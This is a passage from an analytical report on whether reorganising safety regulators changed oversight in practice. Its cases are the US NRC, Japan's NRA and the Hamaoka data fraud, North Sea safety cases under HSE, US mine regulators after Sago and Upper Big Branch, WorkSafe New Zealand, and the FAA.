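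| Five commissioners poorly suited to managing an emergency | A 1980 plan gave the chairman executive authority and emergency powers |

The last two changes needed Congress or the president, but none of them needed a new regulator. The NRC also issued no full-power operating licence for more than a year after the accident. Its rule-making continued well into the 1980s, and the thesis *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* follows it to 1985. That year the NRC adopted a rule on "backfitting", which means applying new requirements to existing plants. Staff normally had to show that a new requirement would bring a substantial gain in safety that justified its cost. The rule made them consider older plants more systematically, as Kemeny's inquiry had wanted, but it also gave companies grounds to resist new requirements.

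The accident gave everyone a strong reason to be stricter, and a replacement agency might have changed more or faster. Still, the changes fit the multitask model, in which rewarding safety more can increase safety work without splitting the agency.

### The 2025 order to reform the NRC

By 2025 the NRC's most powerful critics had the opposite complaint, that it was too cautious and too slow. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May that year. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the order gave the NRC 18 months to revise all its regulations and guidance to balance safety concerns against the benefits of nuclear energy for the economy and national security. Clark (2026), in *How Trump's Nuclear EO Has Transformed The NRC*, calls the order the most sweeping reform of the agency in a generation.

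The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and one year to decide whether an existing reactor may keep running. A state government's summary, *Executive Order 14300* (2025), adds that the NRC had to reorganise, cut staff and create a fast route for small reactors. The official text, the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), opens its statement of purpose with the country's need for abundant energy. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had already required the NRC to add efficiency to its mission statement. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended.

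The NRC has kept its name and remains separate from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power. But an instruction to weigh the industry's economic benefits gives the NRC something close to the competing mandates that Congress tried to remove in 1974, so a president can apparently bring back much of the old conflict without restructuring the agency.

Whether this will weaken licensing depends partly on how staff treat the deadlines. A deadline alone doesn't lower the safety standard, and an official who runs out of time can refuse an incomplete application. But a smaller staff under pressure to approve reactors may ask fewer questions instead. Counting refusals and the technical questions asked per application would help show which happens.

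### Japan's regulator inside the economy ministry

Until 2012, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's reactors from within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved back and forth between NISA and the rest of the ministry. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*, reactors supplied almost 30% of the country's electricity before March 2011, and plans at the time would have raised that share to 50% by 2030.

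In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. A parliamentary inquiry under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It said the industry had captured the regulators, who let companies delay protective measures. The government's own inquiry, under the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, was less accusatory but also called for a regulator with more independence and expertise.

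Parliament passed the law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in June 2012, before the two final reports came out in July. The NRA opened that September.

### What came with the new authority

The replacement was a bundled reform, and the bundle was unusually large:

- Five commissioners run the NRA. The prime minister appoints them with parliament's consent, and although the NRA belongs administratively to the environment ministry, the minister can't direct its decisions.
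- New safety standards took effect in July 2013. They cover natural disasters and terrorist attacks.
- Existing plants have to meet the new standards before they can restart, and must also meet any later ones.
- The law limited a reactor's life to 40 years, with one possible extension of up to 20.
- Staff of the NRA's secretariat may not transfer to government offices that promote nuclear power. The law allowed exceptions during the first five years.

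Only the first and last items concern the regulator's structure and its ties to METI. Parliament could have imposed the others on NISA, although an agency inside METI might have applied them less strictly. The rule on transfers addresses a problem that Kemeny's inquiry had found in the NRC, where long-serving staff kept their attitudes after changing employer. But the rule could not give the NRA new people at the start, and most of its first staff came from NISA.

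### Applications, approvals and review times

The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, publishes the date of every application for a reactor review. Its *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026) shows that by August 2026 companies had applied for reviews of 25 existing reactors and two under construction. In September one company withdrew two of those applications.

| Outcome | Reactors |
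|---|---|
| Approved and restarted | 15 |
| Approved but not restarted | 3 |
| Refused | 1 |
| Withdrawn after misconduct | 2 |
| Still under review | 6 |

The review times below are this report's own calculations from JAIF's dates. The median for the 18 approved reactors is about three and a half years.

| Reactors | Years from application to decision |
|---|---|
| Takahama 1 and 2 | 1.1 |
| Sendai 1 and 2 | 1.2 |
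| Mihama 3, Takahama 3 and 4 | 1.6 |
| Ikata 3 | 2.0 |
| Genkai 3 and 4 | 3.5 |
| Ohi 3 and 4 | 3.9 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7 | 4.2 |
| Tokai 2 | 4.4 |
| Onagawa 2 | 6.2 |
| Shimane 2 | 7.7 |
| Tsuruga 2 (refused) | 9.0 |
| Tomari 3 | 12.1 |

The count of one refusal in 19 decisions probably understates the effect of the new standards, because companies tend not to apply for reactors that they expect to fail or that would cost too much to upgrade. Between 2015 and 2019, owners retired 11 commercial reactors outside Fukushima, and another eight that still count as operable have never entered review. The new standards probably explain many of these cases.

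Long reviews are ambiguous too, because they might reflect demanding officials, badly prepared companies or a shortage of reviewers. The pattern by reactor type is consistent with close scrutiny. Reviews of all five approved boiling-water reactors, the general type that failed at Fukushima, took more than four years, while reviews of 12 of the 13 approved pressurised-water reactors took less. Design may not fully explain the difference, because different companies own the two types and their sites have different geology.

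The number of idle reactors also makes the NRA look stricter than it has been. All of Japan's reactors had stopped by May 2012, before the NRA existed. Even after approval, a plant needs the consent of local governments, which JAIF notes is not legally binding, and may need years of construction work. The NRA approved Takahama 1 in 2016, but the reactor did not resume commercial operation until 2023. Approvals have not sped up recently. Tomari 3, which the NRA cleared in a preliminary decision in April 2025, was the first reactor to pass since 2021, according to The Japan Times.

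After Fukushima, the old regulator, NISA, and its replacement, the NRA, each reviewed the same two Ohi reactors. In early 2012 NISA accepted the results of their "stress tests", calculations of how much stress beyond its design limits a plant could withstand. The reactors restarted that July, according to the timeline in *原子力発電所マップ2026* (2026). A year later their owner had to apply to the NRA under new standards, and this review took almost four years. Caution after the disaster affected both reviews, so it can't easily explain the difference. The new standards can explain much of it, because checking a plant against a full set of rules takes longer than judging a stress test. The comparison suggests that the 2012 reform changed licensing a great deal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the regulator's independence.

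### The Tsuruga refusal and the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa order

In November 2024 the NRA refused to approve Tsuruga 2, its first refusal under the new standards. The standards do not allow important reactor buildings to stand above a fault that may move, and the owner, Japan Atomic Power Company, could not convince the NRA that no such fault ran beneath the reactor. The NRA had also found that the company had rewritten geological records from the site, which hurt the company's case, and the review stopped for long periods.

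Japan's earlier regulators had allowed this reactor to operate since 1987, so the refusal is strong evidence that a plant can now be rejected on grounds that did not stop it before. But experts advising NISA had raised doubts about the fault in April 2012, during the agency's last months. A reformed NISA might also have refused, though it seems less likely that METI would have let it do so in 2024, when the ministry badly wanted more reactors running.

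The NRA has also acted against plants that it had approved. Operators must build a backup control facility, for use after a terrorist attack, within five years of getting approval for their main construction plans. JAIF records that the NRA decided in 2019 to shut down reactors whose owners missed this deadline. Sendai 1 missed it and had to stop in March 2020, and its facility was not ready until that November. The shutdown is better evidence of firmness than a long review of an idle reactor, because the plant had met every other requirement and was earning money.

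The NRA approved units 6 and 7 of TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in December 2017. It then learned that an employee had entered the control room with a colleague's identity card and that equipment for detecting intruders had been out of order. In April 2021 it prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible. It lifted the order in December 2023, and unit 6 returned to commercial operation in April 2026, more than eight years after its approval.

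Few politicians would have defended TEPCO, the company responsible for Fukushima, over a security failure, so the order is weaker evidence of the NRA's willingness to resist pressure than its length suggests. The Sendai shutdown is stronger evidence because it involved a company with a better reputation.

### Longer lifetimes and meetings with the ministry

Critics think the NRA has given way on how long reactors may run. In May 2023 parliament passed a law that allows operation beyond 60 years. Jiji Press' *中部電、さらなる困難直面＝再稼働計画、完全白紙化* explains that companies can add the time spent in NRA review to the old 60-year limit, but not stoppages for which they were responsible. A reactor that lost ten years to its review could therefore run until 70 years after it opened. The law also moved the decision on lifetimes to METI. The NRA still checks whether old plants remain safe, after 30 years and then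 at least every ten years.

The NRA argued in its defence that how long a country uses its reactors is a question of energy policy, a position it had taken in 2020, well before the government proposed the change. Regular technical checks may also be a better safeguard than a fixed age limit, because reactors wear out at different rates. But one of the five commissioners, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, voted against the new system in February 2023. He said that no new scientific finding had prompted it and that it did not improve safety. Regulators rarely make such disagreements public.

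The way the change came about was more damaging. In late 2022 the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, revealed that officials in the NRA's secretariat had met METI officials several times to discuss the change before the commissioners took it up in public. The public had no proper minutes of these meetings. The meetings show a weakness in the 2012 design. The law protected the five commissioners from ministers and restricted staff transfers, but most technical and legal preparation takes place in the secretariat, where former METI officials held the top posts by 2022. The meetings do not prove that METI dictated the outcome, and officials had to coordinate because two laws needed amending together.

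Critics can also point to decisions on individual plants. The 40-year limit set in 2012 was supposed to allow extensions only in exceptional cases, but JAIF lists eight reactors that have received one and none that has been refused. As with restarts, owners had already retired many of the weakest candidates. Even so, extensions have become a normal part of the licence, because every applicant has obtained one.

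### How Hamaoka's owner deceived the regulator

The most serious recent test of the NRA began with false earthquake data. Chubu Electric Power's Hamaoka plant stands on the Pacific coast near the Nankai Trough, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company applied in 2014 to restart unit 4 and in 2015 to restart unit 3. To win approval, it had to calculate the strongest shaking that might occur at the plant, which determined how strong the buildings and equipment had to be.

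Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that Chubu told the NRA it had produced 20 simulated earthquake waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average. Employees had actually picked the wave they wanted first and then selected 19 others that made it look average.

In a hypothetical example, honestly selected simulations give an average strength of 100. An employee could choose a wave of 80, then search many simulations for 19 more that also average about 80. A reviewer who sees only those 20 waves would find that the chosen one is close to their average. To discover the fraud, the reviewer would need the discarded simulations, an independent calculation or someone inside the company willing to talk.

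For years, the NRA failed to detect that the operator of the Hamaoka nuclear plant had falsified earthquake data. *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (The Japan News, 2026) reports that the NRA broadly approved the company's estimate of shaking in September 2023 and its tsunami estimate in October 2024. According to AP, a whistleblower contacted the NRA in February 2025, and it began an investigation. The company admitted the falsification to the NRA in mid-December and disclosed it publicly on 5 January 2026. Two days later the NRA halted its review of the plant without waiting for the company's own inquiry, and its chair, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the conduct "outrageous".

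An independent committee of lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments it suspected. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that the committee concluded that the falsification began by 2012, before Chubu applied for the restart, and that employees felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. Managers had dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. Chubu's president and chairman resigned, and the company formally withdrew its applications on 25 September. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications* reports that this was the first withdrawal because of misconduct, and that the company had tried to hide the selection by overwriting data after NRA officials began their interviews.

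In November Chubu sent an improvement plan to the industry minister and announced penalties for seven former executives, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). If Chubu applies again, the NRA will start the review from the beginning.

At Hamaoka, once the NRA had evidence, it stopped a review that had lasted more than a decade and that the government wanted to succeed. This counts against the simple explanation that old ties made the regulator lenient. But the NRA also failed at the technical task Japan had created it to do. Its officials depended on the company's own calculations, much as NRC inspectors in 1979 depended on companies' records. Independence from METI does little to reduce this dependence, because the companies still own the sites, the data and most of the expertise. Hiroshi Yamagata, a safety engineering professor quoted in The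 Japan News, thought the rest of Chubu may also have been unable to check the earthquake work because it required such specialised knowledge.

### Reviews by the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, has also assessed the NRA. It sent a team of experienced foreign regulators to Japan in 2016 to compare the country's system with IAEA safety standards, and another team four years later to see what had changed. The second team reported significant progress and stronger inspections, but asked for more work on radiation protection for workers and on transport safety, according to a statement the NRA published. Nuclear Engineering International lists a new inspection programme with increased powers among the achievements the team identified. Before these changes, the NRA had evidently been weaker at inspection than its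 tough licensing reviews might suggest.

Another IAEA team visited from 26 January to 6 February 2026, and Japan received its report in May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, which represents the government that invited the review, says the IAEA observed "a highly independent regulator with clear leadership".

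NISA received similar praise before the Fukushima accident. In 2007 an IAEA team found that it was effectively independent of METI's energy office, though the team suggested making this clearer in law. The accident four years later showed that this independence had meant little in practice. These teams can check a regulator's legal powers, its procedures and whether it has carried out earlier recommendations. In a visit of one or two weeks, they are less likely to discover that officials defer to companies or that a set of earthquake waves is false. Their specific criticisms are therefore more informative than their general verdict on independence.

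### Whether the old ties are returning

The Communist Party newspaper Akahata reports a recent version of the critics' case in *原発規制緩和撤回を/岩渕氏、規制委を批判/参院調査会* (2026). In June 2026, Tomo Iwabuchi, a member of the upper house, accused the NRA of relaxing rules and streamlining its reviews in response to the industry's wishes, and demanded that it reverse course. Her party opposes nuclear power, so she had a strong reason to interpret the changes unfavorably, and a review that takes 12 years may well contain delays that don't improve safety. But the NRA is under pressure, because Japan's 2025 energy plan calls for maximum use of nuclear power, replacing an earlier aim of reducing dependence on it.

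The record suggests that Japan's reform changed oversight in practice. The NRA made the owners of existing reactors meet new standards, refused to approve one reactor and shut others that missed a deadline. The evidence that METI has regained influence is stronger for general policy, such as reactor lifetimes, than for decisions about particular plants. The NRA refused Tsuruga 2 the year after the lifetime law passed, and halted Hamaoka after the government had committed itself to more nuclear power. Both decisions would be surprising if the NRA had simply returned to NISA's habits.

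It is much harder to say how much of the change came from independence. The American split made the NRC independent in 1975 but brought in few new people and no new standards for old plants comparable to Japan's, and Kemeny's inquiry found that the old attitudes persisted. Japan introduced new standards at the same time as it made its regulator independent, and it had a powerful reason to enforce them. The contrast suggests that separation does more when other reforms come with it, though comparing two countries with very different accidents can't settle the question.

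Independence probably matters most once public alarm fades and the government wants reactors running, as is now the case in Japan. Checking companies' earthquake calculations independently would make reviews slower and more expensive, while the industry is asking for faster ones. If the NRA shortens its reviews without finding another way to detect selectively chosen data, a company could repeat Chubu's method, and the NRA would again have to rely on a whistleblower.

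## What inquiries found after reorganisations in mining, North Sea oil and aviation

Governments have also reorganised the regulators of mines, offshore oil and aviation. The other changes that happened at the same time differed even more among these cases than between the two nuclear ones.

| Case | Change in organisation | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| North Sea oil, 1991 | Transfer from the energy department to HSE | Far more money and staff, then safety cases |
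| US mines, 1973 | Split within the Interior Department | Very little |
| US mines, 1978 | Transfer to the Labor Department | A new law on inspections, training and miners' rights |
| New Zealand workplaces, 2013 | New stand-alone regulator | New mining rules, then a new safety law |
| US aviation, 1996 | None | The regulator lost its duty to promote the industry |
| Norwegian oil, 2004 | Split from resource management | Very little |
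| Norwegian oil, 2024 | New name | Duties had spread beyond oil and gas |

### Piper Alpha and the move to HSE

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, tried to restart a pump that was out of service for maintenance. They did not know that colleagues had removed its safety valve. Flammable condensate leaked and exploded, and 167 men died. The platform's permit-to-work system, meant to stop one job from endangering another, had failed, and so had the handover between shifts.

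The Department of Energy, which oversaw both oil production and offshore safety, inspected the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the explosion. Its inspectors missed faults that were easy to find. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety", as Vielvoye (1990) reported in the Oil & Gas Journal.

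The inspectorate was short of people. In Parliament (Hansard, 1990), Labour's Frank Dobson claimed that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations, and that 9 of the safety section's 46 posts had been vacant. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, presumably on a broader count. But Cullen did not think more people doing the same work would be enough. He doubted whether the department's kind of inspection, which sampled the condition of a platform, could ever reveal how well a company managed safety.

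According to Wakeham, Cullen found no evidence that Department of Energy officials had put production before safety, and recommended the transfer for reasons other than independence. Wakeham was defending his own department, so his summary deserves some caution. Still, a regulator with no interest in production could also have too few inspectors, poor guidance and the wrong method. The decision to move offshore safety to HSE was also closer than it looks in hindsight. In 1980 most members of an earlier committee had preferred to leave it with the Department of Energy, and Cullen favoured HSE only "on balance".

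HSE set up its Offshore Safety Division in April 1991. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, by its first head, Barrell (1992), reports that the division started with about 100 staff and had 226 a year later, 108 of them inspectors, with a target of about 400 by April 1994. The government promised to raise the budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. In March 1992 Parliament gave HSE the power to enforce offshore law in its own right, and made it unlawful to sack a worker for acting as a safety representative.

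The reform combined several changes, and much of it did not depend on the transfer. The Department of Energy could have hired more inspectors, and it had already raised their pay by 23%. In 1989 it had also made companies fit emergency shutdown valves to their pipelines. HSE did bring experience of a different method, which the department lacked. Since 1984 it had assessed safety reports from hazardous plants on land, and Barrell's staff could draw on that work when they began to assess platforms. In this respect the move resembles the transfer of American thrifts to an established bank supervisor with its own way of examining banks.

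### How a safety case changes an inspector's job

An inspector who samples equipment can spot a corroded ladder. A failing permit system is harder to detect, because a file of neatly signed permits may give no hint that the night shift never reads them. Cullen wanted companies to explain how they controlled such dangers, and inspectors to test the explanation. Under the regulations that followed in 1992, this works in four steps:

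1. The company writes a safety case for each installation. It identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident, estimates the risks and shows that it has reduced them as far as is "reasonably practicable". It may leave out a safeguard only if the cost would be badly out of proportion to the risk, and it has to prove this. It must also describe its safety management, its arrangements for audits, and the refuge and escape routes for its workers.
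2. HSE's specialists examine the case and send the company written queries, called Issue Notes, ranked by seriousness.
3. HSE accepts the case or declines to. Since the end of November 1995, nobody may legally operate a British offshore installation without an accepted case.
4. Inspectors go offshore to find out whether the company does what it wrote, and whether its own audits catch problems.

In a later debate, Wakeham said the regulator's new role was to probe the company's assessments, audit its monitoring and test the results (Hansard, 1991). Managers at Piper Alpha had assumed the permit system worked because they heard no complaints about it. Under the new approach, an inspector could ask when someone last audited the permits, what they found and what the company did about it. Acceptance also gave the regulator a stronger position offshore than on land, because an offshore company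 had to persuade HSE before it could operate, while a company on land only had to supply information.

The Issue Notes are the best evidence that officials did something new. By March 1995, HSE's staff had sent 13 notes of the highest level, which a company had to resolve before HSE would accept its safety case, and 575 of the next level, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). In a sample, almost 45% concerned engineering, 40% the analysis of hazards and risks, and only 15% management systems, which Cullen had thought the main weakness. Companies' responses included fitting new equipment and improving the fire protection of escape routes.

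HSE also estimated the effect on risk at 13 installations. The companies' calculations implied about four deaths a year across all 13 before improvements and 1.19 after, a fall of about 70%. These predictions assumed that companies would finish the planned work. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall, so risk at the typical installation fell much less. HSE acknowledged that other laws, commercial changes and the industry's own response to the disaster had probably contributed.

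In interviews by Aberdeen University researchers, nine of 21 companies said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management. Ten of the other 12 said that Cullen's report had been the main influence, and some managers named the disaster itself. The report had proposed safety cases, so companies may have been preparing for rules that they knew were coming. The researchers estimated that the industry had spent £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on safety cases by the end of 1995, which suggests that the reform was not only for show.

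Some of that money went on paperwork. Managers complained of bureaucracy, and companies often hired outside contractors to calculate the risks, which does little to help the people who run a platform understand them. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said the requirement for an accepted case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks, but almost one in four thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE. The method also relies on companies' honesty. An owner who falsified data, as the owner of Japan's Hamaoka plant did, could deceive a safety case assessor too.

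### Injuries and gas releases since the transfer

No one can compare gas leaks before and after HSE took over, because its database of leaks, described in HSE's *Hydrocarbon releases system*, begins on 1 October 1992, eighteen months after the transfer. People use figures from this database to judge the reform, which created the database on Cullen's recommendation.

Leaks have fallen since then, though not steadily. Companies reported 241 in 2001/02, 11% fewer than the year before, according to WiredGov's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2* (2003). Mondaq's *HSE warns oil and gas industry to improve offshore safety* reports a sharp rise in serious leaks in 2009/10. The table combines that article's provisional figures with later ones from HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) and OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), a summary by an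 industry body.

| Period | Major and significant releases | All releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2008/09 | 61 | – |
| 2009/10 | 85 | – |
| 2012 | 47 | 105 |
| 2017 | 30 | 108 |
| 2021 | 16 | 91 |
| 2024 | 27 | 92 |
| 2025 | 19 | 67 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Reporting rules changed in 2013 and 2015, and HSE listed spills of diesel and helicopter fuel separately in the earlier rows, whereas they are graded by severity in the last two. Falling production also makes the totals look better. HSE counted 67 releases per million barrels of daily output in 2012, and the rate was 67 again in 2021.

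Injuries follow a similar course. The rate of deaths and major injuries rose from 106 per 100,000 workers in 2008/09 to 192 the next year. It had fallen to 131 in 2011/12, although two workers died that year, according to SHP's *First fatalities for five years dampen offshore safety improvements*. Four workers died in the ten years to 2021. These are good figures for dangerous work, but falls and crushed hands are a poor guide to the risk of another explosion. In 2018 HSE warned companies that safety had stopped improving, according to its *Process safety leadership of offshore operators* (2025).

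British waters have not had another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in 38 years. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, one major accident every 20 years, the chance of going 38 years without one, even with no reform, would be about 15%. This is stronger evidence that reform helped than a decade without a major accident would be, though luck could still explain it.

Enforcement can change sharply without a reorganisation, so a change that follows one may have another cause. HSE's offshore inspectors issued 17 enforcement notices in 2012 and 50 in 2014, with no transfer or split of the regulator in between, then 28 in 2021. The number of faults they recorded fell from 1,152 in 2017 to 752 in 2021, partly because inspections fell from 141 to 114. Faults per inspection also fell, from about 8.2 to 6.6, which could mean safer platforms or less thorough visits.

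The independent panel that reviewed the British system after Deepwater Horizon thought well of it, according to the government's summary, *UK oil and gas regime has high standards but can still improve* (2011). The North Sea is probably the best example of a transfer of regulatory responsibility that coincided with a real change in oversight. That change is easiest to trace to the safety case and the additional staff. HSE's experience on land helped with both, but no one can confidently credit the transfer with more than that.

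### Two moves for American mine inspectors

The United States moved its mine inspectors to a new agency twice in five years, first with almost no other change and then with a major new law. Until 1973 the Bureau of Mines, part of the Interior Department, both encouraged mineral development and enforced mine safety. The Interior Secretary then gave enforcement to a new Mining Enforcement and Safety Administration (MESA) within the same department. According to MSHA's official history page *1973* (2015), he wanted to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. He did not need Congress to approve this, and inspectors kept their existing powers.

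In March 1976, two explosions at the Scotia coal mine in Kentucky killed 26 people, three of them federal inspectors. The following year Congress passed the Mine Act, which moved enforcement from the Interior Department to the Labor Department and gave the agency its present name, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). The Byrd Center's *The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977* describes this move as one of the most controversial parts of the bill. Supporters could argue that the Interior Department would always care about production, while the Labor Department existed to look after workers.

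The table compares these steps with the laws of 1969 and 2006, which strengthened enforcement without reorganising the regulator. Its sources are MSHA's summaries of mining law and MSHA's *1977*.

| Step | Where inspectors worked | What changed in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Bureau of Mines | Fines for every violation, criminal penalties for wilful ones, stricter coal standards |
| 1973 | MESA, in the Interior Department | Nothing |
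| 1977 Act | MSHA, in the Labor Department | Four inspections a year at every underground mine and two at every surface mine, compulsory training, rescue teams, stronger protection for miners who complain, an independent commission to hear appeals |
| 2006 | MSHA, unchanged | Emergency plans for each underground coal mine, prompt reporting of accidents, higher penalties |

Coal inspectors gained less in 1977 than the table suggests. The 1969 law had already required four inspections a year at underground coal mines, and the Mine Act extended this requirement to mines for metals and other minerals. It also stopped treating some standards for those mines as advisory. Marshall (1981), who had been Labor Secretary at the time, wrote in *The Labor Department in The Carter Administration* that the Act had affected virtually every aspect of mine safety. He was describing his own department's work,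 but the list of changes supports his claim.

MSHA says that deaths fell sharply under the Mine Act, and over several decades they did, from 272 in all American mines in 1977 to well under a hundred a year by the 2000s. The early figures for coal give less support to the idea that either reorganisation saved lives. Coal mining killed 260 people in 1970, 132 in 1973, 139 in 1977 and 133 in 1980. Deaths roughly halved in the three years after the 1969 law began to take effect, while the inspectors still worked for the Bureau of Mines, then barely changed through both reorganisations. The number of coal miners grew by more than half between 1973 and 1980, so the risk to each miner did fall, but it had been falling faster before the inspectors left the bureau.

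Deaths fell after the 1969 law gave the Bureau of Mines stronger powers, but before anyone removed its conflict of interest. That makes it hard to argue that the conflict had been the main obstacle. The figures don't prove that the law caused the fall, since deaths had been unusually high before it and mining methods were changing too.

### Failed inspections at Sago and Upper Big Branch

By 2006 mine inspectors had worked in the Labor Department for almost 30 years and had no duty to promote mining. In January that year an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia led to the deaths of 12 miners. MSHA reviewed its own conduct before Sago and two other fatal accidents of 2006, and found that inspectors had done incomplete work and that supervisors had not caught it. The agency created an Office of Accountability to check on its districts. Congress passed the 2006 law, which MSHA summarises,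 with large fines for "flagrant" violations. Injuries fell at mines after they received these fines.

Four years later, on 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, another West Virginia coal mine. Massey Energy, the owner, had allowed coal dust to build up, and the dust turned a small ignition of methane into a massive blast. MSHA reviewed itself again. Safety+Health's *MSHA review describes enforcement mistakes at UBB* reports the review's finding that, in the 18 months before the explosion, inspectors had not examined parts of the mine, had missed accumulations of coal dust and flaws in the ventilation plan, and had let Massey delay work to reduce dust.

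The reviewers traced these failures to budget cuts, turnover among managers and inexperienced inspectors. WRTI's *Mine Safety Agency Reports Failures Before Deadly Explosion* (2012) quotes their view that inspectors were dedicated but sometimes "limited by their inexperience, inadequate direction, training, and supervision". Kemeny's inquiry had made similar criticisms of nuclear inspectors in 1979, and Cullen had made them of the Department of Energy. Each of these regulators had a different relationship to the promotion of its industry.

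MSHA did not accept that its mistakes had contributed to the deaths. George Fesak, who led the review, said there was "no evidence linking the actions of MSHA employees to this tragedy", according to ISHN's *MSHA inspectors failed to follow policy prior to UBB tragedy* (2012). The outside experts whom Labor Secretary Hilda Solis had asked to check the agency's work disagreed. They concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and "possibly could have prevented" it, as quoted by WSWS (2012), a socialist news site.

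The outsiders' argument is stronger. If coal dust made the explosion so deadly, and inspectors overlooked dust that it was part of their job to find, better inspections would at least have improved the miners' chances. Massey is still chiefly to blame, and it might have let the dust build up again after an inspector left. But an agency has an interest in finding that its own errors made no difference, which is a good reason to have someone else judge them.

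MSHA's *Corrective Action Plan* states that the agency had addressed every recommendation of its review by the end of 2013. The agency had also made changes after Sago, but inspectors at Upper Big Branch still failed to follow established procedures. The reorganisations of 1973 and 1978 had given American miners a regulator with a single purpose, and the 1977 law specified how often it must inspect, but these changes could not ensure that inspectors walked the whole mine and recognised its hazards.

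### Pike River and WorkSafe

The explosion at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine on 19 November 2010 killed 29 men. The mine was new and behind schedule, and the company pressed ahead with production before ventilation and methane drainage were adequate. In its 2012 report, the Royal Commission that investigated the explosion severely criticised both the company and the Department of Labour, which had two mining inspectors. It recommended a new agency that would deal only with health and safety.

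WorkSafe New Zealand opened in December 2013. As in the North Sea, the new body was part of a larger package of reforms. The government had already created a unit for high-hazard industries in 2011, when the old department was still in charge, and new mining regulations restored much of what earlier governments had repealed. The Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 then raised penalties and gave company directors a personal duty to make sure their firms complied.

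New Zealand soon had very few underground coal mines, so it would probably have avoided another disaster like Pike River under almost any regulator. Mining deaths therefore can't show whether the reorganisation worked. A different hazard, which had received much less attention after the disaster, provided a better test.

On 9 December 2019 the volcano on Whakaari, also called White Island, erupted while 47 people were there, most of them tourists. Twenty-two died. Operators of risky outings such as volcano tours had to register with WorkSafe and pass a private safety audit. The government asked David Laurenson, a senior lawyer, to examine how WorkSafe had supervised the tours. In 2021 he concluded that its work between 2014 and 2019, its first years, had fallen short of good practice. The government had created WorkSafe because its predecessor paid too little attention to a dangerous workplace.

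The reform seems to have been too narrow. By 2019, ministers had rebuilt the oversight of mines, with specialist inspectors and detailed rules, but had left volcano tours to a registration scheme that predated WorkSafe. These changes fit this explanation better than the alternative, that the reform was shallow and WorkSafe had inherited the old department's habits. A new agency doesn't automatically become good at regulating every hazard in its remit, and it tends to assign its experts to the hazard that caused the last disaster.

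After the eruption, WorkSafe charged 13 organisations and people. Several pleaded guilty, although in 2025 the High Court overturned the conviction of the company that owned the island. Prosecution after a disaster is a form of oversight, but counting only prosecutions would make WorkSafe seem strict and overlook how much less active it was while boats were still taking tourists to the crater.

The government has since changed WorkSafe's direction without replacing the agency. In 2025 Brooke van Velden, the minister responsible for workplace safety, told WorkSafe to focus more on advice and less on enforcement. She also proposed to concentrate legal duties on "critical risks" that could kill or seriously injure people, and to exempt small, low-risk businesses from many other requirements. The government planned to write these changes into law in 2026.

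Focusing on critical risks is sensible in principle, and might have directed attention to Whakaari. But advice works best when a company wants to comply, and Pike River's managers were under pressure to produce coal. Ministers could change how a regulator behaves without changing its name or independence, as with the American order to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the same year.

### The end of the aviation regulator's promotional duty

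The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a rare case of a regulator whose legal duty was changed without a reorganisation. For decades the law had required it both to keep flying safe and to encourage civil aviation. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, and critics said the FAA had been too friendly to a fast-growing airline. That October Congress removed the duty to promote the industry, but the FAA kept the same offices, staff and powers.

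Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that FAA staff had not properly understood this software when they approved the aircraft. The House transport committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much of the approval work to Boeing, and that its managers had sometimes overruled their own experts when Boeing objected.

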